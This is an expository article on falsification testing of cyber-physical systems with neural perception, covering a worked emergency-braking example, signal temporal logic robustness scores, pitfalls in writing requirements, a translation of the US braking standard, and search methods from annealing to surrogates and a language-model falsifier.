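# Falsifying signal temporal logic requirements of cyber-physical systems with learned perception

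## The closed loop, its perception network and the search for failures

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software and physical parts constantly act on each other. NIST's *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines such systems as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components" and lists health care, traffic control, factories and energy supply among their uses. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors measure the road ahead, a program calculates whether a crash is near, and the brakes come on if the driver does nothing. In many such systems, a neural network turns camera images into facts the program needs, such as "obstacle ahead". This perception network has learned from examples, and nobody can list in advance the images it will get wrong. Falsification tests whether its mistakes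 matter by simulating the whole system many times under changing conditions and searching for a run that breaks a safety requirement.

Automatic emergency braking is already standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement by NHTSA, the country's road-safety regulator. In preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, the systems had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard, and asked for data on cars that brake when nothing is there.

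*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), a conference paper expanded into a journal version in 2019, presents what its authors describe as, to their knowledge, the first method for falsifying temporal-logic properties of closed-loop systems with machine-learning components. (A temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements about how a system behaves over time.) Engineers already had tools that searched simulations of cars and other machines for failures, and machine-learning researchers had methods for fooling image classifiers. But the methods for fooling classifiers tested only the network, so they didn't show whether its errors would make the car crash.

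### A car, a radar and a camera

The example used throughout is an invented car whose motion is simple enough to work out by hand; the published experiments use more detailed models. The car drives at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A radar detects the obstacle once it is within 30 m, and a camera with a perception network can detect it from farther away. The brakes engage half a second after the first detection by either sensor, and the car then slows at 6 m/s² until it stops.

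During the delay the car covers 0.5v metres. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which is v²/12 here. So

stopping distance = v²/12 + 0.5v

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) that comes to about 26 m, and at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to about 43 m.

Real automated cars have more stages between the sensor and the brake. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) describe the usual order in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. A perception system takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and estimates where the car is relative to the things around it. A path planner turns the estimate into a short-term plan, and a tracking controller turns the plan into commands for the accelerator, brakes and steering. The car's movement then changes the data its sensors receive, which makes the system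 a closed loop. The planner can therefore correct a mistake it made on one image when it gets the next. But mistakes can also compound, because a small steering error puts the car slightly out of position, and the next image is taken from there.

To study the loop without wrecking cars, engineers run it in a simulator. Dreossi and colleagues define the simulator as a function, sim, that takes the state of the system at time t, the input at that time and the time itself, and returns the state one short step Δ later:

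s(t + Δ) = sim(s(t), u(t), t)

For the braking car, the state s is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The input u is what reaches the system from outside, mainly the camera image. The starting speed and distance are strictly part of the first state, but the tester can also choose them, and Dreossi and colleagues count them among the inputs in their braking example. Applying sim repeatedly produces a trace, which lists the times, states and inputs for the whole run. If the distance reaches zero anywhere in the trace, the car has crashed.

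### What accuracy on test images leaves out

The simplest perception network is a classifier that gives each image one of two labels, such as 1 for "obstacle" and 0 for "no obstacle". A false positive is a 1 when the road is clear, and a false negative is a 0 when there is an obstacle on it. Developers evaluate the network on a test set of images whose correct labels they know. The error rate is the percentage of these images that the network mislabels, counting both kinds of mistake, and the accuracy is 100% minus the error rate.

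If the camera network in the example misses the obstacle in every image, a car travelling at 15 m/s still stops in time, because the radar detects the obstacle at 30 m and the car needs only 26 m to stop. At 20 m/s the car crashes, although the network's error rate is the same. The radar again detects the obstacle at 30 m, but the car travels 10 m of that distance during the delay and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h).

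Accuracy also doesn't show whether mistakes come singly or in runs. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, the obstacle comes into the camera's view at 60 m, and the camera takes ten images a second. The network has to report the obstacle before the car is 43 m away from it, which leaves about 0.8 seconds, or about eight images, and one correct answer is enough. If the network missed obstacles in 5% of images, each miss independent of the last, it would miss all eight about once in 26 billion approaches. But eight images of the same obstacle, in the same light, within one second, are nearly identical, so a network that misses the first will probably miss the others. It would then miss all eight in closer to one approach in twenty, even though its accuracy is 95% in both cases.

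In simulations by Dreossi and colleagues, one network misclassified an image of a car less than 5 m away, but the error had no effect because the braking system did not use the camera at that range. Another network classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but the car using it still hit an obstacle.

Most perception mistakes on real roads seem to be harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives from two public datasets to calculate how much braking or swerving each mistake by three detection systems would demand. They point out that standard scores penalise a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 m straight ahead. Between 65% and 93% of the mistakes fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The share of harmless mistakes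 may be higher, because their filter ignores lanes. On one dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. However, no car in the recordings reacted to a mistake, and Kaul and colleagues say that such scores cannot replace closed-loop testing.

Even so, the more accurate of two detection networks is often the safer one, though not always. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several scores for these networks follow the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.70, which leaves about half of the variation in collision rate unexplained. A score that also penalises a network for placing objects farther away than they are, or for covering only part of them, had a correlation of 0.925.

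When a network steers a car by itself, small errors can add up. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested steering networks on stored images and in a simulated drive. Whenever the results disagreed, the stored images gave the more optimistic one, because errors too small to matter on any single image accumulated until the car left its lane. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) found the same asymmetry. Large errors on stored images always led to severe violations in the drive, but many violations in the drive had no counterpart in the stored images, so a good score on those images did not show that a network was safe. When a radar backs up the camera, as in the braking car, even a bad score may not mean that the system will fail.

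Parts of the system other than perception contributed heavily to the best-known crash of an automated test car, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by the US accident investigator NTSB, states that the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 mph, the car's speed, it would cover more than 100 m in 5.6 seconds, and the simple car above would have needed about 44 m to stop. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle, and the design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the severity of an impact. That was left to the human operator, who was looking down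 towards her phone. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. A test of the classifier alone might have revealed the misclassification, but it would not have revealed the missing brake command that made it so dangerous.

False positives also cause problems. One phantom object in the recordings that Kaul and colleagues studied lasted 19 seconds. It never required hard braking at any one moment, but the needless slowing added up to 26 km/h. Drivers have complained about unexpected braking, and the US regulator had about 300 such reports when it opened an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas in 2022. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the regulator closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports. The article does not give the cause of the braking. A car that stopped for every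 phantom object could still satisfy a requirement that covers only collisions.

### Finding one failure, or proving that there is none

Given a simulator and a requirement, falsification searches for a starting state and a sequence of inputs whose trace violates the requirement. One such trace, called a counterexample, is enough to falsify the requirement, and anyone with the same simulator can replay it. Verification is more demanding because it requires a proof that no such trace exists. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) states that falsification is good at finding bugs, but that failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that the system meets the requirement.

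Testers use falsification, which is weaker than formal verification, mostly because verification is out of reach for systems like these. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues observe that the complexity of autonomous systems often rules it out. AlexNet, an image classifier used in several of the braking experiments, has 60 million parameters, and Tuncali and colleagues note that its behaviour is in some ways as hard to characterise as the 1.2 million images that trained it. The rest of the car is no easier to analyse, since it often contains parts from outside suppliers whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect. Besides falsification, Corso and colleagues list two other tasks for a simulator, which are finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

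A deeper obstacle, which Dreossi and colleagues raise early on, is that there is no agreed formal definition of what it means for a perception network to be correct. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images contain a cow, but it is easy to specify that the distance between the car and the cow must stay above zero. Falsification avoids having to define correct vision by placing the requirement on the whole system. The logic of the approach seems to me to be that the network's errors are acceptable as long as the car does not crash.

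### Why nobody can search the images one by one

A simulator and a requirement still leave the question of which inputs to try. For the speed and the starting distance a fine grid would do. The images are the trouble. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images is

256^(1000 × 600 × 3) = 256^1,800,000

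This number has more than 4.3 million digits. Using smaller images hardly helps, because even a 10 by 10 pixel image in pure black and white has 2^100 versions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years, and a run of the braking car needs a whole sequence of images, not just one.

Random sampling works no better, because almost every image in this enormous set is coloured static that a camera on a road would never record. Cleverer pixel searches start from a real photograph and look for a tiny change that flips the network's output, and they usually find one. But Tuncali and colleagues warn that an attack that works on the network alone may not have the same effect on the closed loop, which is built to tolerate some error.

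The images in a run also depend on one another. If the car brakes, the obstacle grows less from one frame to the next, so a tester cannot choose each frame independently. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* treats this as a central difficulty. The controller's inputs are high-dimensional sensor readings that the simulation generates as it runs.

The solution is to search over scenes instead of pixels. Dreossi and colleagues describe a road picture with three numbers, the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness, and a program generates the full image from them. They use one program to search the car's motion and another to search for the network's mistakes. For a stationary obstacle, the distance in the picture is the same as the distance in the simulation, which leaves four numbers to choose at the start of a run: speed, distance, sideways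 position and brightness.

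## Writing the requirement as a formula with a numerical score

A search over speed, distance, sideways position and brightness needs a rule that a program can apply to the trace of each run to decide whether the car crashed. It helps if the rule also returns a number for how far the car was from crashing, because the search can then try to lower that number. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a temporal logic for numerical quantities such as speed and distance. Each STL formula is true or false of a given run, and it also has a score, called its robustness, that can serve as this number.

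### The grammar

The smallest formula, an atom, compares one quantity with zero. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write atoms as h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) holds the values of the system's signals at time t and h is any function that turns them into a number. "The speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Three operators then combine atoms into larger formulas:

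- ¬φ means that φ is false.
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ means that both are true.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until", means that φ₂ is true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and that φ₁ holds up to that moment.

Most practical requirements use two abbreviations. F[a,b] φ, "eventually", stands for true U[a,b] φ, so φ must hold at least once in the window. G[a,b] φ, "always", stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, so φ must hold throughout the window. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) can be defined using "not" and "and". F or G without a window covers the rest of the run.

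Whether a run satisfies a formula can depend on the formula's time window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues require that a simulated car's speed not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, written G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). In one run the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window and passes 120 shortly after the window ends, so the run satisfies the formula. In another the speed reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, so that run is a counterexample.

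### From true or false to a number

Robustness follows the structure of the formula. An atom scores its own margin, h(x(t)), and each operator combines the scores beneath it.

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ is false | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true | the larger of the two scores |
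| G[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | the smallest score of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at least once in the window | the largest score of φ in the window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some t′ in the window, and φ₁ holds from t to t′ | for each t′, take the smaller of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s lowest score from t to t′; then take the largest result |

The braking car starts at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, and the requirement is G(d > 0), where d is the distance between them. If the camera reports the obstacle at once, the car stops after 43.3 m. The distance falls from 50 m to 6.7 m and stays there, so the robustness is +6.7. If the camera misses the obstacle, the car covers 20 m before the radar detects anything and needs another 43.3 m to stop. It stops 13.3 m beyond the obstacle, so the robustness is −13.3.

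The second number is possible only if the simulator lets the car keep driving through the obstacle. A simulator that stops at contact would return 0 for this run and every other crash, regardless of impact speed.

A score of 0 does not show whether a run satisfies the requirement. A car that stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle satisfies d ≥ 0 and violates d > 0, yet both formulas score 0. Tuncali and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from strictly positive or negative scores. They also interpret the size of the score as a margin. If another run's distance differs from that of the +6.7 run by less than 6.7 m at every moment, the other run also satisfies the requirement.

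The 2019 article by Dreossi and colleagues uses a different sign convention. It writes atoms as p(x) < 0 and gives them the robustness p(x), so a true atom would have negative robustness, although the article also equates positive robustness with satisfaction. Setting h = −p removes the conflict.

### Five requirements for a car that sees

A car with a perception network can fail in ways other than crashing. Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements for an automated car. In the formulas below, C means that the gap between the car and an object is smaller than a tiny threshold, which counts as a collision. W means that the object is physically visible to a given sensor, and D means that the sensor detects it. E is the error in the object's estimated position, and e is the largest error the engineers tolerate. B means that the car is using more than half of its braking force, and R marks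 the moment when such braking ends. P means that a simple model predicts a collision, assuming that everything keeps its current speed and rate of turn.

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No collision | G ¬C |
| R2 | Timely detection | G((W ∧ ¬D) → F[0,t₁](D ∨ ¬W)) |
| R3 | Bounded localisation error | G((W ∧ (¬D ∨ E > e)) → F[0,t₁](¬W ∨ (D ∧ E < e))) |
| R4 | No sensor fault followed by a collision | G ¬(G[0,t₁](¬C ∧ W ∧ (¬D ∨ E > e)) ∧ F(t₁,t₂] C) |
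| R5 | No needless braking | G(¬G[0,t₁](B ∧ ¬P) ∧ ¬(R ∧ F(0,t₂](R ∧ F(0,t₂] R))) |

R1 covers every crash, whatever the cause, but not camera failures that don't lead to a crash. R2 requires that whenever an object is visible but undetected, the sensor detects it within t₁ seconds unless the object goes out of view first. At 15 m/s the radar alone stops the example car in time, so with a camera that detects nothing, the car passes R1 but fails R2. Each detection resets the time limit, so if the camera takes ten images a second and t₁ is one second, a network that detects the obstacle only in every tenth image still passes R2.

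R3 covers the case where the network reports the obstacle promptly but in the wrong place. If the network tells the planner that a car 50 m ahead is 70 m ahead, the planner may brake too late, and this error would not violate R2.

R4 fails when a sensor has missed or misplaced a visible object for t₁ seconds and a collision follows soon after. Tuncali and colleagues used it for a left turn in which another car runs a red light. Collisions were easy to produce in that scenario, but many did not help the designers, for example because the other car was too fast to avoid. R4 picks out the crashes that follow a perception failure. The failure may not have caused the crash, and Tuncali and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. If the example car is travelling at 20 m/s and an obstacle appears 40 m ahead, a crash after the camera misses the obstacle violates R4. But the car needs 43.3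 m to stop, so it would have crashed even with a perfect camera.

Only R5 penalizes a car for being too cautious. Its first half rules out hard braking for t₁ seconds when no collision is expected, and its second half rules out three brake releases in quick succession. R5 does not penalize gentle braking. The 19-second phantom object in the previous section's recorded drives never required hard braking, so R5 would probably have missed it.

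Two of the five requirements are logically redundant. A run that violates R4 contains a collision and so violates R1, and a run that violates R2 also violates R3 if the sensor and t₁ are the same. R2 and R4 are still worth having because they sort failures by kind, which makes the failures easier to debug. *STLSat* (2026) describes automatic checks for such redundancy and for sets of requirements that no run could satisfy together. When a set is contradictory, such a tool can identify the conflicting formulas.

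The five formulas also differ in how informative their scores are. W and D are yes-or-no quantities with no natural margin, so R2's score gives a search little information about near misses. The score of a crash under R1 has a lower bound, because Tuncali and colleagues measure the gap between the outlines of the car and the object, and that gap cannot be negative.

Some requirements, such as "the gripper is not holding the object", have no obvious quantity to put in an atom. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds atoms for these cases from reference images. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the atom's score is a threshold minus the distance to the nearest reference. In the paper's example, the distance rises over four images from 0.327 to 0.427, past a threshold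 of 0.409, as the gripper grasps the object, and the robustness of "always not grasped" ends at about −0.02. The verdict then depends on a second network and on a well-chosen threshold. This method is rarely necessary in a simulator, where the position of every object is already available.

### Requirements that are precise and wrong

STL makes a requirement exact, but it can't make it the right one. "Never collide" is a good example. Tuncali and colleagues warn that when other road users can move, a search for violations of R1 will steer them into the car on purpose, and if they are agile enough no car could escape. They suggest applying R1 only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car ought to be able to avoid a crash. For the braking car, the assumption is that the obstacle starts beyond the stopping distance:

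(d₀ > v²/12 + 0.5v) → G(d > 0)

Here d₀ is the starting distance. If the car starts at 40 m and 20 m/s, the left side is false by 3.3 m, so the formula scores +3.3 even though the car crashes. It's simpler to leave such starts out of the search.

The opposite mistake is to write a requirement that a useless car would satisfy. A car that never sets off satisfies R1, so R1 has to be paired with something like R5. There is a trade-off between the two, because a network that reports obstacles more readily will miss fewer real ones but report more that aren't there.

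People also misread formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge whether a set of STL constraints guaranteed that an agent would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could meet the constraints, or invalid because some permitted plan would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

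Participants erred mostly by accepting specifications that allowed the agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Presenting the constraints in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with the field were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

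In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up with 55 people and only two possible answers. Participants were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some had to draw example paths before answering, and software checked some of those paths against the formula, but neither step made a significant difference. Both studies used games that participants had never seen before, so an engineer checking a formula for a familiar car may do better. The habit of accepting a formula after one good example is still worrying for anyone who signs off safety requirements.

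It is also possible to make mistakes when writing the formula. For example, the intended requirement might be that whenever the obstacle is visible, the camera detects it within a second, G(W → F[0,1] D). A misplaced bracket gives (G W) → F[0,1] D, which applies only to runs in which the obstacle is visible the whole time. Any run that starts with the obstacle out of view would then pass, even if the network never detects the obstacle. A simple precaution is to score a few runs whose verdict is already known before starting the search, including a crash, a near miss and a car that brakes unnecessarily.

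### Metres, metres per second and other ways to score

The minimum causes trouble when a formula mixes units. Suppose the requirement is that the distance stays above zero until the car has slowed to below 1 m/s, which must happen within ten seconds:

(d > 0) U[0,10] (1 − v > 0)

When the camera works, the car stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle and the speed atom reaches its maximum of 1. The robustness is the smaller of 6.7 (metres) and 1 (metres per second), so it is 1. Every run in which the car stops at least a metre short gets this same score, so the search cannot use the score to distinguish a comfortable stop from a narrow one.

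In the failing run, where only the radar works, the robustness is −7.4. This value comes from the moment when the car is 7.4 m past the obstacle and still moving at 8.4 m/s. The moment matters only because the distance and speed margins are equal then. With speed in km/h, the same run scores −11.8. Changing units can't turn a pass into a failure, but it can change which of two runs scores worse, and so where the search goes next. Dividing each quantity by a typical value, such as 50 m for distance and 20 m/s for speed, puts the margins on a comparable scale, although someone still has to choose those values.

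The minimum has another peculiarity, which is that it depends on a single moment. Suppose two cars record these distances in metres at five successive moments:

- car A: 6, 3, 1, 3, 6
- car B: 6, 2, 2, 2, 2

A is less safe by the minimum (1 against 2), but B is less safe by the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product (2.5 against 3.2), because B stays close for longer. The minimum seems the natural measure for a requirement that forbids contact, but a long spell at close range may be a better sign that a slightly different run would end in a crash.

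Averages need care, because a car that drives safely for a minute and then hits something has a healthy plain average. Smooth substitutes for the minimum, which suit methods that follow gradients, can err the other way. A standard one for n scores r₁ to rₙ is

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k r₁) + … + e^(−k rₙ))

which lies below the true minimum by at most ln(n)/k. If the car stops half a metre short and stands there for 100 samples, then with k = 5 this formula gives −0.42, a violation that never happened. A larger k shrinks the error but brings back the sharp corners that the smoothing was meant to remove.

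In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) compared three scores on a simulated braking car that had to stay at least 2 m from the car in front. The scores were the classical minimum, one built from arithmetic and geometric means, and one that combines smoothing with sums over time. Of 10,000 runs, a different one was the least safe under each score. Under the minimum, it was the run with the single closest approach, while under the score based on means, it was a run with a marginally larger minimum in which the cars stayed close for longer. After ten rounds of adaptive search, the three scores led to similar estimates of the probability of a crash, and between 40 and 52 of the last 100 runs failed. The scores had behaved differently in the earlier rounds, so the choice may matter more when there is time for only a few simulations.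 For a single requirement in a single unit, the plain minimum seems a reasonable default, since its sign always agrees with the verdict and its size is easy to interpret.

### Translating a clause of the US braking standard

Official test rules are a good source of requirements because their wording has already been debated. The US standard for emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, and eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives its text as of August 2026. An amendment on govinfo, the US government's document site, took effect in January 2025 and removed superfluous language from the test requirement for approaching another vehicle. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the September 2029 deadline stands unless the regulator, NHTSA, adopts its proposed delay, and that a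 court challenge to the standard is on hold. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add checks on malfunction warnings.

Under clause S5.1.3 the car "must provide a forward collision warning and subsequently apply the service brakes automatically", so that it does not collide with the vehicle ahead. No warning is necessary if adaptive cruise control is on. Let w mean that the warning is on, A that adaptive cruise control is on, and b that automatic braking slows the car by at least 0.15 g, which is the standard's own definition of the onset of braking. One translation is

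(A ∨ (¬b U[0,T] w)) ∧ F[0,T] b ∧ G[0,T](d > 0)

The run starts five seconds before the car would reach the other vehicle at its current speed. If the other vehicle is stationary and the test speed is 20 m/s, the car starts 100 m away. In this example, ten seconds is long enough for T.

Even this short clause leaves choices to the translator. Suppose the warning and the brakes come on at the same instant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define "until" so that the left side must still hold when the right side becomes true, and the run fails. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into STL, requires the left side to hold only up to that moment, so the same run passes. The word "subsequently" favours the stricter reading. The official test also ends at contact. A simulation that did the same would score every crash at zero, so the simulated car has to be allowed to drive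 on.

The rest of the standard determines which runs count. If the driver does not brake, the car may approach a stationary vehicle at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h. The test takes place in daylight on a dry road, without rain or fog, and the car may not drive towards a low sun. These limits set the ranges of the search, so a crash in fog would not violate this clause.

A car that warns and brakes on every road, empty or not, would also satisfy the formula as written. The standard addresses this in a separate clause, S5.3, which is tested with a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in road works. When the driver isn't braking, the car's automatic braking must stay below 0.25 g. As a formula, this is G(0.25 g − a > 0), where a is the deceleration the automatic braking causes. The example car brakes at 6 m/s², about 0.61 g, so it would score −0.36 g if its camera mistook the plate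 for an obstacle.

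## Searching for a failing run with a temporal-logic falsifier

Because a run that violates the requirement has negative robustness, a program can look for violations by looking for low scores. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write falsification as a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u), 0) over x₀ and u

Here x₀ is the starting state, u is the input signal, M(x₀, u) is the run the simulator produces from them, and ρ is the robustness of the formula φ at the start of that run. The search can stop at the first negative value of ρ, so it doesn't have to reach the true minimum.

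Much of the work in this field builds on two general tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo. Dreossi and colleagues use Breach in their braking experiments. S-TaLiRo has a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, that lets users plug in their own search methods. The tools need to be able to run the simulator, but they don't need access to its equations.

### One search, step by step

An input such as the accelerator pedal's position can change at every moment, so a falsifier cannot search over all possible signals. Instead, it chooses the signal's value at a few evenly spaced times, called control points, and interpolates between them.

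The standard example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Its inputs are a throttle setting from 0 to 100 and a brake setting from 0 to 325. The car starts at rest, the run lasts 50 seconds, and the requirement is the speed limit from the previous section, G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. The search then goes as follows:

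1. Propose ten numbers.
2. Interpolate them into a throttle signal and a brake signal, and simulate the car.
3. Compute the robustness, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input. Otherwise record the score, choose ten new numbers and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first proposal is full throttle at the first three control points and zero for everything else. This produces the near miss from the previous section, with a robustness of +0.42. The throttle's control points are 8.3 seconds apart, so the third is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. Because the fourth is zero, the throttle falls during the last few seconds of the window, and the car stays just under the limit. Full throttle at all seven points produces the counterexample, with a robustness of −0.21.

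More control points allow more realistic signals, but they also give the search more numbers to choose. The format of the signal matters too, as shown by results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Each falsifier gets ten searches per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. One requirement for the same car is that it stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for random sampling under two sets of rules. When entrants could choose the format of the inputs, random sampling found a counterexample in one search out of ten, after 923 simulations. When the inputs had to be constant steps, it succeeded in all ten searches, after about 20 simulations on average. A search can therefore miss a failure simply because its signals rarely take the shape that causes it.

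### Choosing the next input

Random sampling ignores the scores. It is easy to run on many computers at once, and it works well when failures are common. For example, it takes about eight simulations to push the transmission car's engine past 4,750 revolutions per minute. But in ten searches totaling 15,000 simulations, it never found a run that broke the speed limit of 120. Random samples almost never land among the failing inputs, which sit in one corner of a ten-dimensional box, where the throttle is close to its maximum and the brake close to zero for the whole window.

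Simulated annealing makes small changes to the current input. If the new score is lower, the search moves to the new input. If the new score is higher by Δ, the search still moves there with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. An input that scores 0.2 worse has an 82% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 2% chance at T = 0.05. The early willingness to accept worse inputs helps the search climb out of local minima, which are inputs that score better than their neighbours but aren't counterexamples. The method needs no gradients and little computation of its own, so it suits fast simulators. It can still get stuck. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately picked requirements that annealing violated in 55% to 90% of 1,000 searches. In the remaining searches, annealing missed a counterexample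 that was there to find.

Evolutionary methods work with a group of inputs at a time. A common one, CMA-ES, draws a group from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the inputs with the lowest scores, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards them. This suits problems where several inputs must change together, such as more throttle with less brake, and a tester can simulate the group in parallel. The falsifier ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a search over the parts of the formula, scoring one part numerically at a time so that a quantity in the thousands, such as engine speed, does not mask the car's speed.

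When each simulation is slow, it is worth using more computation to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried input, and the search tries an input where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high. The method works best with few inputs and a score that changes smoothly. A variant, Part-X, divides the search space into regions and fits a separate model in each, which allows for sudden jumps between regions.

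A learned surrogate imitates the system itself. The falsifier simulates some runs, trains a fast model on them, and searches that model for a failure. It then tries the failing input on the real simulator. If the real run is safe, the falsifier adds it to the training data or rules that input out, and searches again. ARIsTEO, one such tool, targets simulators that take hours per run. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use either a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate, and note that the network takes considerable computing power to build and search, while the tree takes less. FReaK fits a linear model in transformed variables, so an exact optimiser can find the input with the lowest robustness in the model.

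The methods so far usually fix the whole input signal before a run begins. With reinforcement learning, a program chooses the input step by step, after seeing how the system has responded, and learns from a reward that grows as robustness falls. This suits long runs in which the right moment to act depends on what has just happened, but the simulator must be able to pause at each step. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two such algorithms with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to the best inputs. Each method had 20 searches of up to 200 runs on the transmission car. On a speed-limit requirement, the learning algorithms succeeded in 65% and 100% of searches, and the other two methods in none. On one gear requirement, the cross-entropy method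 did best, succeeding in 85% of searches, compared with 75% and 10% for the learning algorithms. Akazaki and colleagues think this is because a gear takes only whole-number values.

The next round of the competition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the methods' results can differ on a single requirement. The table gives results for the limit of 120. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its figures are from 2025.

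| Tool | Search method | Successful searches out of 10 | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | random sampling | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | surrogate | 0 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 0 | – |
| ForeSee | CMA-ES and a search over the formula | 8 | 472.6 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo with Part-X | Bayesian optimisation by region | 10 | 34.9 |
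| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 | 30.7 |
| FReaK | surrogate | 10 | 4.8 |

The comparison is rough because ForeSee and CRLFal used step-shaped inputs, and the first Ψ-TaLiRo entry had only 1,500 simulations for all ten requirements for the transmission car. Still, ATheNA's failure is surprising, because its hand-written hints rewarded high throttle and low braking. The two surrogate tools are at opposite ends of the table, so knowing a method's type doesn't help much in predicting how well it will do.

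Neither year had an overall winner. FReaK came closest in 2025, and each of the other tools did well on some requirements. The organisers also replayed the submitted inputs for the models their checker supported. The checker rejected some inputs from FalCAuN, which examines signals only at discrete times and so can miss what happens in between.

### A language model as the falsifier

A person who knows what a throttle does would break the speed limit on the first attempt. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which lets a large language model use this kind of knowledge. The prompt contains the formula, the name and range of each input, and the last ten inputs with their scores. It also includes some of the resulting output values and the critical time, the moment that determined the score. The model replies with one new input, the simulator runs it, and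 the result goes into the next prompt.

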